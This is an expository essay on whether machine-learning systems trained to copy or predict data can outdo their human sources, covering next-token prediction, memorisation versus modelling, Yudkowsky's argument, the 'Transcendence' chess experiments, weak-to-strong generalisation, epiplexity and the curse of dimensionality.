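# Can machines that learn by copying come to understand what people cannot?

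## What it means to copy, to model and to understand

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Most modern systems learn by a kind of copying. Developers collect a large body of data, such as text, photographs, weather records or DNA sequences, and adjust a program until it reproduces or predicts that data well. Whether such a program can do more than reproduce its data is an open question. It might also learn how the data came about, and in some fields it might do so better than any person. The atmosphere and the genome are good places to look for this, because the behaviour of each depends on millions of numbers at once, more than anyone can keep in mind.

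### How a network learns to copy

The program is nearly always a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns one list of numbers (the input) into another (the output). The steps contain adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Language Models* (2023), Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith compare a parameter to a knob on a box. Their smallest example is a spam filter with a single knob, which sets how many rude words an email may contain before the filter rejects it. GPT-3, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026), too many for anyone to set by hand.

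An automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the network's parameters. It relies on a loss function, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns zero for a perfect match and a higher number for a worse one. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The computer runs some examples through the network, calculates the loss, and uses calculus to find which small change to each parameter would lower the loss fastest. It makes those changes and repeats the process, often millions of times. Serrano and colleagues compare this to a walker in the mountains at night who feels for the steepest way down, takes one careful step and repeats until the ground is flat. Just as the walker can end up in a shallow dip next to a deeper valley, training can settle on parameter values that no small change would improve, even though better ones exist.

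Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of what people wrote. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which each position in the text can use information from other positions. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes every request to such a model as, underneath, a request to say how a fragment of text might continue. The same method works on data that no person wrote, such as weather records, where today's winds and pressures can be the input and tomorrow's the correct answer.

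A low loss on the training examples proves little, since the network may have memorised them. Developers therefore hold some data back and use it to test generalisation, which is accuracy on cases that were absent from training. If the test data leaks into training, a high score is no better evidence than full marks from a student who saw the exam weeks early. Serrano and colleagues treat the ban on such leaks as the first rule of experiment in their field, but people break it, often by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contamination, meaning test questions that turn up in the training data, among the reasons why published scores can mislead.

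Some famous superhuman systems learned through reinforcement learning rather than by copying alone. In reinforcement learning, training rewards or penalises a system for the results of its own actions, such as winning or losing a game. The physicist Amar Vutha recounts in *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?* that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, overtook the best chess programs after about a day of playing against itself. Because AlphaZero learned from its own games, its success is not evidence about copying.

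### Memorising and modelling

There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a multiplication table for them has 81 million entries. A program that stored this table could correctly multiply any two four-digit numbers, but it couldn't multiply two five-digit numbers, which would require a table a hundred times as large. The method children learn at school fits on a page and works for both.

The table is an example of memorising, which means storing information about particular training examples that does not help with new ones. The school method is an example of modelling, which means capturing regularities of the process that produced the data, so that new cases can be worked out. If the training data cover only a tenth of the table, a test on the rest will distinguish the two, but if they cover the whole table, no test on four-digit numbers can. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine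 that carries on intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) notes that sceptics see today's chatbots as practical approximations of that machine.

Real networks do not always fall clearly on one side. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. The digits of the two factors, from right to left, are *a*₀ to *a*₃ and *b*₀ to *b*₃. For each column *k* of the answer, the school method adds all the products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k* and the carry from the previous column. The last digit of that total goes into the answer and the rest carries to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which puts 0 in the answer and carries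 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In longer numbers the middle columns are harder, because each combines many digit pairs and a carry that depends on every column before it.

One network was trained only on multiplication questions and their answers. It got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. A second network was first trained on examples with the intermediate steps written out. The researchers deleted some of the steps at each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained, and this network got 100% of the products right. The first network had not memorized the products either. It learned the digits at the two ends of the answer, then stopped improving and never got four middle digits right. So a network of this size can learn the method, but ordinary training on correct answers may fail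 to find it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models also combine stored fragments, rough shortcuts and compact general rules. Experimenters can measure how much of a given network is memory.

### Three senses of "beyond human reach"

The phrase may mean, first, that a task involves more numbers than a person can handle. The multiplication table and the payroll of a large company are already beyond human reach in this sense. But this implies nothing about understanding, since anybody with a pencil can check any single entry.

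A stronger claim is that a machine is right more often than the best experts. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses a network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless ones and melanomas, and whose makers claim that it outperforms dermatologists. But doctors already know well why the look of a mole matters. The common claim that a machine can never beat the people it copies is about accuracy, and it can be settled by counting how often each is right.

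The last sense is comprehension, where people could not grasp what the machine has captured even if someone explained it to them. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives a reason to expect this. Good human theories are short. Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse, for example, has four variables, and a scientist can run it in her head. A network need not be that brief, so whatever it captures may be too long for anyone to hold in mind. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. They believe, but offer no proof, that a machine that truly understood something should always be able to explain it to a human expert, however far it lay beyond present knowledge. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "grasp", because a reader can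 check every line of a thousand-page proof and still not see why the theorem is true.

### Four tests of understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls its subject "a protean concept", and there is no generally accepted definition. But Beckmann and Queloz find wide support for the broad idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Several tests can check for this in a machine, and they can give different results for the same network.

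**Accuracy on new cases** is the easiest to measure. It rules out a pure lookup table but not shortcuts. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. If the held-back photographs also show wolves on snow, that classifier will still score well.

**Accuracy out of distribution** means accuracy on cases that differ in kind from the training data, such as wolves on grass, or five-digit numbers for a network that has seen only four-digit ones. The mole classifier learned mostly from white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. A program that rates film reviews may misjudge reviews of electric toothbrushes. Serrano and colleagues point out that "runs for a long time" is praise for a toothbrush but probably not for a film. Such failures show where a captured regularity stops holding, but they don't necessarily mean the network captured nothing. Sullivan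 holds that the mole classifier still helps doctors understand the group it covers.

To find **internal structure that matches the process**, researchers have to look inside the network. Bai and colleagues tried to read the running column total off the internal activity of their two multiplication networks with a simple linear formula, which worked far better on the successful network. They also traced how that network's first layer stores products of digit pairs and its second layer fetches the ones needed for each answer digit. A matching quantity could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so a careful researcher also alters it to see whether the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures, and reached full strength only for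 that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge, which showed that the pattern was driving the output. Researchers must already know a good deal about a process to look for a match, which limits this kind of test for the atmosphere and even more for the genome.

**The ability to explain or teach** is the most demanding criterion for understanding. Krenn and colleagues propose a test with a machine as teacher, a human student and a human referee. The machine teaches the student a scientific theory and its typical consequences, and the referee then questions each of them separately. The machine passes if the referee cannot tell the quality of their explanations apart. This is too easy for known science, because a language model can copy a good explanation from its training text, and Krenn and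 colleagues want new understanding. The test may also be impossible to pass for science beyond human comprehension, because the student has to explain the theory too, however well the machine has captured it.

### Is prediction enough?

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every chemical reaction and every particle experiment. They say scientists would use it constantly but would still want to know how it arrived at its answers. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought the feeling of understanding was a psychological by-product with no place in the philosophy of science. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks replied with an observable criterion for understanding. On their account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation, and the oracle does not give them such a theory.

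The usual historical example is astronomy. Ptolemy's circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets rather well for more than a thousand years, and according to The Transmitter, Newton's theory was at first hardly more accurate. But Newton's theory applied more widely. Vutha notes that the same law covers rockets and falling apples, and that astronomers' trust in it led them to planets nobody had seen. By contrast, *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017) argues that theories yield predictions only where a theory exists, whereas machine learning offers "naked prediction" in every case, and that explanation and unification might just be predictive success under other names. The two views are closer than they sound, because Newton beats Ptolemy on predictive success alone if one counts predictions about apples and undiscovered planets, and a test of accuracy out of distribution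 would show the difference. The remaining dispute is whether an explanation is worth having for its own sake once the predictions are equally good everywhere.

Researchers also disagree about whether the machine itself can be said to know anything. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not, because it only predicts sequences, and knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world. Beckmann and Queloz answer that we can infer very little from the training task about how a network accomplishes it. The multiplication networks support their point, since both had to produce the same products but only one came to contain the method. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan objected to readers who had taken him for a reductionist.

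People may also gain understanding with the help of a network that has none. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is a lack of independent evidence that the patterns the network uses are the ones at work in the world, rather than the obscurity of its workings. Doctors have such evidence for networks that assess moles. They have much less for Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records and seems to rely partly on which tests a physician chose to order. Philosophers still contest this account, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats such networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it.

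## Whether a copier can outdo its sources

The simple argument that a copier cannot outdo its sources holds only under fairly narrow conditions, though most of the known ways around it are less impressive than they first sound. The argument is that people wrote the text language models learn from, and a perfect copy of people would write what people write, so training can at best produce a machine as good as those people. Researchers have tried to prove this argument and to build cases in which it fails.

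### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a model trained to predict human text is not limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His example relies on factoring being harder than multiplication. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 with a pencil and get 8,051, but recovering 83 and 97 from 8,051 means trying one divisor after another, and for numbers many hundreds of digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer finishes in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list whose lines each give the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. The list's author chose the primes and multiplied them, but a language model has to predict the primes from the product, and it can give the right ones a high probability only if it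 can factor. Its prediction error would keep falling as it got better at factoring, long after it had surpassed the author.

Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict laboratory events that the writer only had to observe. A writer may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict word by word, in a single pass. Yudkowsky argues that even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because foreseeing which mistake a person will make takes more knowledge. He compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

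A later restatement of the argument, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s but never found the law behind its motion. A model that had to predict the next entry in his journal would lower its loss by working out how planets move, even though Brahe didn't know. Brahe is hardly the source of the numbers, because they come from the motion of Mars. The same is true of weather records and DNA sequences, so human understanding was never likely to limit what a model could learn from them.

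These arguments concern what the loss rewards, and rewarding an ability does not guarantee that training will produce it. Yudkowsky himself says that no GPT will factor large numbers. In a review of his post on the forum LessWrong, one defender agreed that knowing the lowest possible loss does little to predict the loss a particular system will reach. The Brahe example comes with a similar caveat, that whether today's designs, training methods and data are enough is a separate question.

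### A planning task that next-token training fails to learn

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a puzzle to show how wide this gap can be. The puzzle is a star with a centre and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links between neighbouring points, the number at the centre and the number at the tip of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to that tip. An easy way to do this is to start at the tip, follow the links back to the centre, and write the result in reverse.

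The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 such puzzles until the models reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new stars of the same shape, the models picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about one time in five.

The cause is how next-token training presents the answer. When the model learns to predict the third point on the path, its input already contains the correct second point, so it can look up the link that leads onward from there without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up hints from its trainer. The cheat works for every point except the one next to the centre, because several links lead out from the centre and the right one depends on the goal.

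Once the model has perfected the cheat, it could still learn to plan only from that one point in the answer. It gets the point right only if every step of the backward search is right, so training gets no signal for partial progress. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, training has to find one combination among 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

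Their follow-up experiments support this explanation. When they gave a trained model a randomly chosen first point, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there. When they asked for the path in reverse order, from tip to centre, even small networks trained from scratch solved the puzzle. They also hid the earlier points of the answer during training, which made the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier stars, but on most stars the model could no longer fit even the training examples.

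This result differs from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate in next-token prediction. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has a chance of more than 85% of making at least one error in 200 tokens. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair those errors, but it could not recover a plan that the model never learned. As with the multiplication networks, the design allowed the right method, but ordinary training did not produce it.

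This counts against assuming that a model will learn whatever the loss rewards. But it is weak evidence that models can't surpass people, because people find the puzzle easy and language models already guess the next word of web text better than people do. Earlier theoretical work, which Bachmann and Nagarajan say is compatible with theirs, also found that models can learn tasks with many steps if the training text spells out those steps before the answer, which the star puzzles don't do.

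### When a copy can beat its best source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define precisely what it means for a model to outdo its sources. Several sources, which they call experts, answer questions, and a reward function scores each answer. A model learns from the pooled answers. It achieves transcendence if its average reward on a test is higher than that of the best single source. The condition is *R*(*f*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ), where *R* is average reward, *f* is the model and *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the sources.

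Suppose first that a model learns to predict a single chess player, who is in a position with five possible moves. He picks the best move 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. The model gets its lowest average loss, about 1.23, by giving exactly these probabilities. A model that gave the best move 90% and each of the others 2.5% would play better, but its average loss would be about 1.54. So training penalises the copy for playing better than its source. If the program then chooses moves at random in proportion to the copy's probabilities, it finds the best move 60% of the time, just as he does.

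When a model copies several sources, it reaches the lowest loss by averaging their probabilities. If its outputs are sampled from those probabilities, its reward is the average of the sources' rewards, which can't be higher than the best source's reward. This is Zhang and colleagues' first proposition, and it states the ceiling argument exactly.

The proposition does not contradict Yudkowsky, because "source" means different things in the two arguments. In the proposition, a source is whatever produces the answers in the data. The list of primes has the right factors after each product, so as a source it is a perfect factoriser, even though its author could not factor anything. A perfect copy would factor no better than the list, but far better than the author.

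Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting in programs that run language models, also gets around the proposition, and it requires no change to the training. The setting usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the chess player's 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.36 and 0.01, and after rescaling the best move has a probability of 90%. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. The copy has learned nothing about chess that its source did not already show. It plays better than the source because he chose the best move more often than any other and split his frequent mistakes among four different moves.

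With many sources, a low temperature works as a majority vote. Suppose two specialists answer questions with five possible answers each. Each specialist is always right in her own half of the subject and guesses at random in the other half, so each scores 60% overall. In either half, the pooled data contain the right answer 60% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. The copy therefore scores 60% when sampled as trained and 100% at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that a copy outscores its best source at low temperatures exactly when the copy's most likely answers score higher than that source.

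A majority vote can also make a copy play worse. Suppose three of five players always choose the same losing move and the other two always choose the best one. A model trained on all five finds the best move 40% of the time if it samples moves as often as the players chose them. At a low temperature, it chooses the most common move and never finds the best one. Voting therefore removes errors that differ from source to source but reinforces errors that most sources share.

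### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess, where every player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game character by character, without seeing a board or being given the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

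The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. As the theory predicts, they did not beat their sources at a temperature of 1. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not beat those players at any temperature.

The improvement came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate, by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the common view that weak players play reasonably until they make one bad blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them avoids most of the blunders.

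Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its training games lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who slips often, but a player rated 1500 differs from a player rated 2000 who slips, because he lacks knowledge that others at his level also lack. To check this, they measured how widely the moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500. They also simulated five experts whose errors they could control, and the copy beat the best of them when the errors differed widely and the temperature was low.

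The simulation supports the mechanism well, but the chess evidence is weaker. Positions from the middle of a game rarely repeat, so the measurement covers mostly openings and endings. There are also only three data sets to compare. A limit on how well a network of this size can play without seeing the board would also explain why none of the models got far past a rating of 1500.

A rating of 1500 is not high either. The 1000 model should still lose more often than it wins against Stockfish's lowest level, and many people on Lichess play much better. The models outdid their sources because the researchers had removed stronger players' games from the training data. Zhang and colleagues write that their work is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

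### Simulated experts

It is hard to tell why a model that copies real players does well, because nobody knows exactly what each player knows. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, avoided this problem by inventing the experts. They took a large network of facts about people, places and occupations and replaced all the names with fictional ones, so that no language model could already have been trained on the facts. Each simulated expert has some of these facts right and the rest wrong, and writes short paragraphs about them. A language model is trained on the paragraphs and then has to complete each fact. They distinguish three ways in which the model can beat the experts.

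**Denoising** again works by majority vote. In this experiment, each expert got a random 20% of the facts right. A model that learned from 100 of them completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. A fifth of the votes is enough for the correct answer to win if the wrong answers are spread over many names.

**Selection** works even when most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better write most of the text on the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test with equal shares of law and medicine, each scores 50%. A model that copies their text scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, without any change of temperature. Zhang and colleagues' first proposition does not apply here,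 because it assumes that all sources answer every question equally often. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for selection to work with two experts, the one who answers a question more often must also tend to answer it better. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model still scored close to 100% when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to what they knew.

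**Generalisation** is needed when no expert knows the answer. One expert might know who employs a woman and another might know where that company is based, so neither can say which city her employer is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, which it learned almost perfectly, and on 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within one expert's field. It correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer for the second relation. More varied wording raised the score to 37%, and early trials suggested that a larger model would not help much.

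The model's score rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalisation into selection, because each written step is then a fact one of the experts knew. The result is less mysterious for that but still nearly as valuable, since much research consists of joining facts that different people hold. Still, generalisation is the only one of the three that can produce answers none of the experts could give, and it has the weakest results.

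### Strong students of weak teachers

A copier can sometimes outdo its source even when it has only one. Burns and colleagues had GPT-2, an early and weak language model, label examples for a task, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 often did the task better than GPT-2, although all the labels it was trained on came from GPT-2. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and in 2025 several groups tried to explain it using models simple enough to prove results about.

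In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) begin with a teacher and a student that both fit a linear formula to data, multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. If the data are noisy, the formula will fit some of the noise, so statisticians add a penalty for large coefficients. A teacher with too small a penalty passes noise on in its labels. A student with its own penalty can reduce that noise while copying and become more accurate than the teacher. The ideal penalty equals the variance of the noise times the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. For 500 inputs, 2,000 examples and a variance of 1, it is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the ideal, the student cannot become more accurate than the teacher in this way.

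The student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if it has an advantage the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani show this for a student whose penalty is lighter on the combinations of inputs that matter for the task, for instance because it has learned from related data. They also analyse tasks with an easy part and a hard part, which they illustrate with conversation in an unfamiliar language. This needs vocabulary and grammar as well as general reasoning. The teacher learns only the language, while the student already has the reasoning from its earlier training and learns the language from the teacher's labels. In these cases the student surpasses its teacher, but not all the sources it has learned from.

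In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student has no such head start. The data resemble pictures made of patches. Some patches carry an easy clue to the right label, some a hard clue, and some only noise. The teacher is too simple to use the hard clues, so it does no better than chance on pictures without easy ones. But many pictures contain both kinds, and the easy clue usually leads the teacher to the right label. A student with a richer design can link that label to the hard clue as well, and can then classify pictures on which its teacher was guessing.

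The student's accuracy depends on how long it trains. When data are plentiful, it becomes almost perfectly accurate early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's wrong labels. Oh and colleagues observed that if training continues until the student reproduces every label, its error rate returns to about the teacher's. With less data, the student does reproduce every label, and whether this harms it depends on how many examples it has. The early success is similar to low-temperature sampling in that the copy does better than its source by not copying the source's errors.

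### More structure than the program that made the data

So far the sources have been people or networks that make mistakes, but a source can also be a simple rule that never errs, such as a short computer program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that a model of the rule's output can contain more than the rule itself if the learner has limited computing power, but not if its computing power is unlimited.

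Finzi and colleagues make the claim precise by defining a quantity called epiplexity, which depends on a limit on computing time. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. To each program's length in bits, they add the number of bits needed to describe the data with its help, which is the average of −log₂ *P*(*X*), where *P*(*X*) is the probability the program gives to the data *X*. Epiplexity is the length of the program with the smallest total. It measures how much structure the learner can find in the data, and the rest of the total measures what still looks random. A series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that gives every outcome the same probability. The repeating series 010101... also has very little, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. Nobody can search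 through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. As a rough guide, it is large when the loss falls a long way and keeps falling for a long time.

A learner can need more than the generating program when it has to work backwards. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model has to reason from the clues to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel, while the author may simply have chosen the murderer first. Finzi and colleagues turned this idea, which is like the list of primes, into an experiment. A program makes a random table of how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each other symbol, and uses it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The model sees the sequence, and the table with the entries for some symbols missing. The program only has to look up its own table. The model learned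 to look up the entries it had and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and its loss matched the best that these two methods can achieve together. Its estimated epiplexity was higher when some entries were missing than when all or none were.

Working backwards can take a great deal of computation. Another experiment used a row of 32 black or white cells that change step by step according to the colours of their neighbours. The researchers hid some of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the row four steps later. The model succeeded, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the same kind of growth prevents language models from working out the list of primes.

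A learner may also need more structure because it has too little computation to follow the rule step by step. Some rules for rows of cells produce small patterns that travel along the row and collide. With enough computation, a model can apply the rule one step at a time and doesn't need to learn anything else. A model that has to jump straight to the final row must instead learn what kinds of pattern there are, how fast they move and what happens when they meet. Finzi and colleagues compared the two approaches on one such rule. As they increased the computation, the model that jumped to the final row got better and its epiplexity rose. Past a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, with much lower epiplexity.

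So the extra structure is a substitute for computation, but it can still be useful, as chemistry is alongside physics. Chemists need concepts such as acids and bonds partly because nobody can calculate a whole reaction from the motion of every electron. Similarly, people know the basic laws of systems such as the atmosphere but cannot apply them to every molecule, so a learner might find useful patterns that appear in nobody's equations. But the general claim that such structure can exceed the generating program without limit is a conjecture. What Finzi and colleagues prove about the growth of epiplexity is far weaker than what they measure in natural data.

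Epiplexity also counts structure whether or not it is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the moves harder to reconstruct. It also gave higher epiplexity, and models trained that way were later better at judging which side was better placed, though no better at chess puzzles. But in the star puzzles, the harder order taught the models nothing useful. This is probably because a partly correct guess about the moves in chess lowers the loss a little, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow, while in the star puzzles only the complete search lowers it.

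### What the proofs leave out

Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume a learner with unlimited data that can represent any function and always finds the best one. They also assume that test questions come from the same range as the training questions. Chess breaks these assumptions because almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so no group of players has ever voted on it. The model has to treat the new position like similar ones it has seen. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it does, since positions with similar prospects of winning produce similar activity inside the network. But the proofs do not cover this step, which the model relies on for most of a game.

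Voting and selection also need errors to be independent, or at least not widely shared. The simulated experts in the denoising experiment made errors at random because the researchers programmed them to, but people learn from the same textbooks and repeat the same misconceptions. Neither method will help with questions that hardly anyone can answer correctly, and those are the questions on which a machine that exceeded human understanding would be most valuable.

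A vote also works best when right answers look alike. Two chess players who both choose well will often make the same move, but two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a sentence, which splits the votes for a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a low temperature improved the scores of several language models on a reading test, where the answers are short phrases from a given passage. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

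None of this work explains how a copier might discover something whose components are missing from its data. Abreu and colleagues call this skill discovery and leave it outside their scheme. Zhang and colleagues say that to cover reasoning they would have to give up the assumption that test conditions match training. The theory also covers only copying, and fewer and fewer of the systems in use learn by copying alone. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that by 2024 the limits of a model trained only to predict human text no longer mattered in practice, because developers were already adding machine-made data and training on human feedback.

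## The data and computation that millions of inputs demand

The input dimension, written *d* below, is the number of separate inputs that a system's output depends on. For the atmosphere and the genome, it is in the millions. No machine could learn a function of a million inputs from examples without assumptions about the system, but ten million examples might be enough if the system has the right structure. Theorists can work out how much data and computation a machine would need to learn systems they have invented, which shows what a natural system would have to be like for a machine to learn it.

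### The worst case

If a million switches together control whether a lamp is on, a full table of the lamp's behaviour has one row for every setting of the switches, or 2^1,000,000 rows (about 10^301,030). If the wiring could be anything, a learner can infer nothing about the other rows from the ones it has seen. Even with a better network, it would still be guessing on practically every new setting after a billion examples.

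Nature is usually less arbitrary, because a small change in the input often makes only a small change in the output. A learner can then estimate the output for a new case from the nearest examples. If there is one input, which varies between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced examples are enough for every new case to be within 0.05 of an example. The same spacing takes 100 examples for two inputs and 10^*d* for *d* inputs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives the classical result that the number of examples needed to reach an error of *ε* grows roughly as (1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*). Here *r* is the smoothness of the function, meaning how many times one can differentiate it and still get a well-behaved function.

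For an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, a function of ten inputs needs ten billion examples if *r* is 1 and 100,000 if *r* is 2. A function of a million inputs needs 10^500,000 examples if *r* is 2. It would need only 100 if the smoothness *r* were 500,000, but Favero considers smoothness that grows in step with the number of inputs implausible in practice. This exponential growth in the data needed is called the curse of dimensionality.

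The data may also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most grids of coloured pixels look like static, and photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. That smaller number then replaces *d* in the formula, but for pictures it is still in the tens or hundreds, according to Favero. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million photographs with an effective dimension of about 50. An arbitrary task of that dimension would need around e^50 examples, which is more than 10^21. Networks do learn to classify these photographs, so the task must have structure beyond smoothness and a reduced dimension.

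### Structure that makes learning possible

One helpful kind of structure is that only a few inputs matter. If only 20 of the million switches are connected to the lamp, the table shrinks to about a million rows, but the learner still has to find out which 20.

A function is easier to learn if it is local, meaning that its output is built from contributions that each depend on a few neighbouring inputs. With a million on/off switches as inputs, an arbitrary function has 2^1,000,000 unknown numbers, one for each setting of the switches. Three neighbouring switches have only eight settings, so a total over all such windows has about eight million unknowns. If the same rule also applies in every window, there are only eight. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have both properties built in. Each unit looks at a small patch of the input, and units at different places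 share their parameters.

Repetition within an input helps most when the data include a separate answer for each part. Two successive weather maps contain many examples of how a patch of air changes given its surroundings, because the same physics applies everywhere. A genome paired with a single diagnosis is only one example, however many letters it contains.

Adding up separate windows cannot describe inputs that are far apart and act jointly. A hierarchy can, because it combines small groups of inputs into parts, and those parts into larger ones, until all the inputs are joined. In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) calculated how large a network must be to represent a function with this structure. A shallow network, with a single layer between input and output, may need about (1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*) units. A deep network that joins inputs two at a time needs about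 (*d* − 1) × (1/*ε*)^(2/*r*), because each of its *d* − 1 joints handles a function of only two inputs. With eight inputs (*d* = 8), an error of *ε* = 0.1 and *r* = 1, the shallow network may need 100 million units and the deep one about 700. With a million inputs, the numbers are 10^1,000,000 and about 100 million. Poggio and colleagues stress that this gain comes from locality at each level and does not require shared parameters.

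Such functions are very common. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of steps with only a few inputs each. The proof works because any efficient calculation can run on a circuit of simple gates, each with a few inputs. A reasonably small deep network therefore exists for every such function.

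But many ciphers are also efficient to calculate. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and others about one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If such functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples of inputs and outputs. So even if a small network can compute a function, there may be no practical way to find that network.

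### A hierarchy that deep networks can learn

We cannot tell directly from a network's size how many examples it needs, which is its sample complexity. To study this, Cagnetta, Petrini and their co-authors invented a family of tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. A program generates each example by starting with a class and replacing it with a group of *s* symbols, much as a portrait consists of a face, a body and a background. It then replaces each symbol with *s* lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels, which gives *d* = *s*^*L* input symbols. For each replacement, it picks at random among *m* alternative groups, called synonyms. The replacement rules are drawn at random once, before any data are made, and no group may stand for two different symbols. The learner sees only the *d* input symbols and the class.

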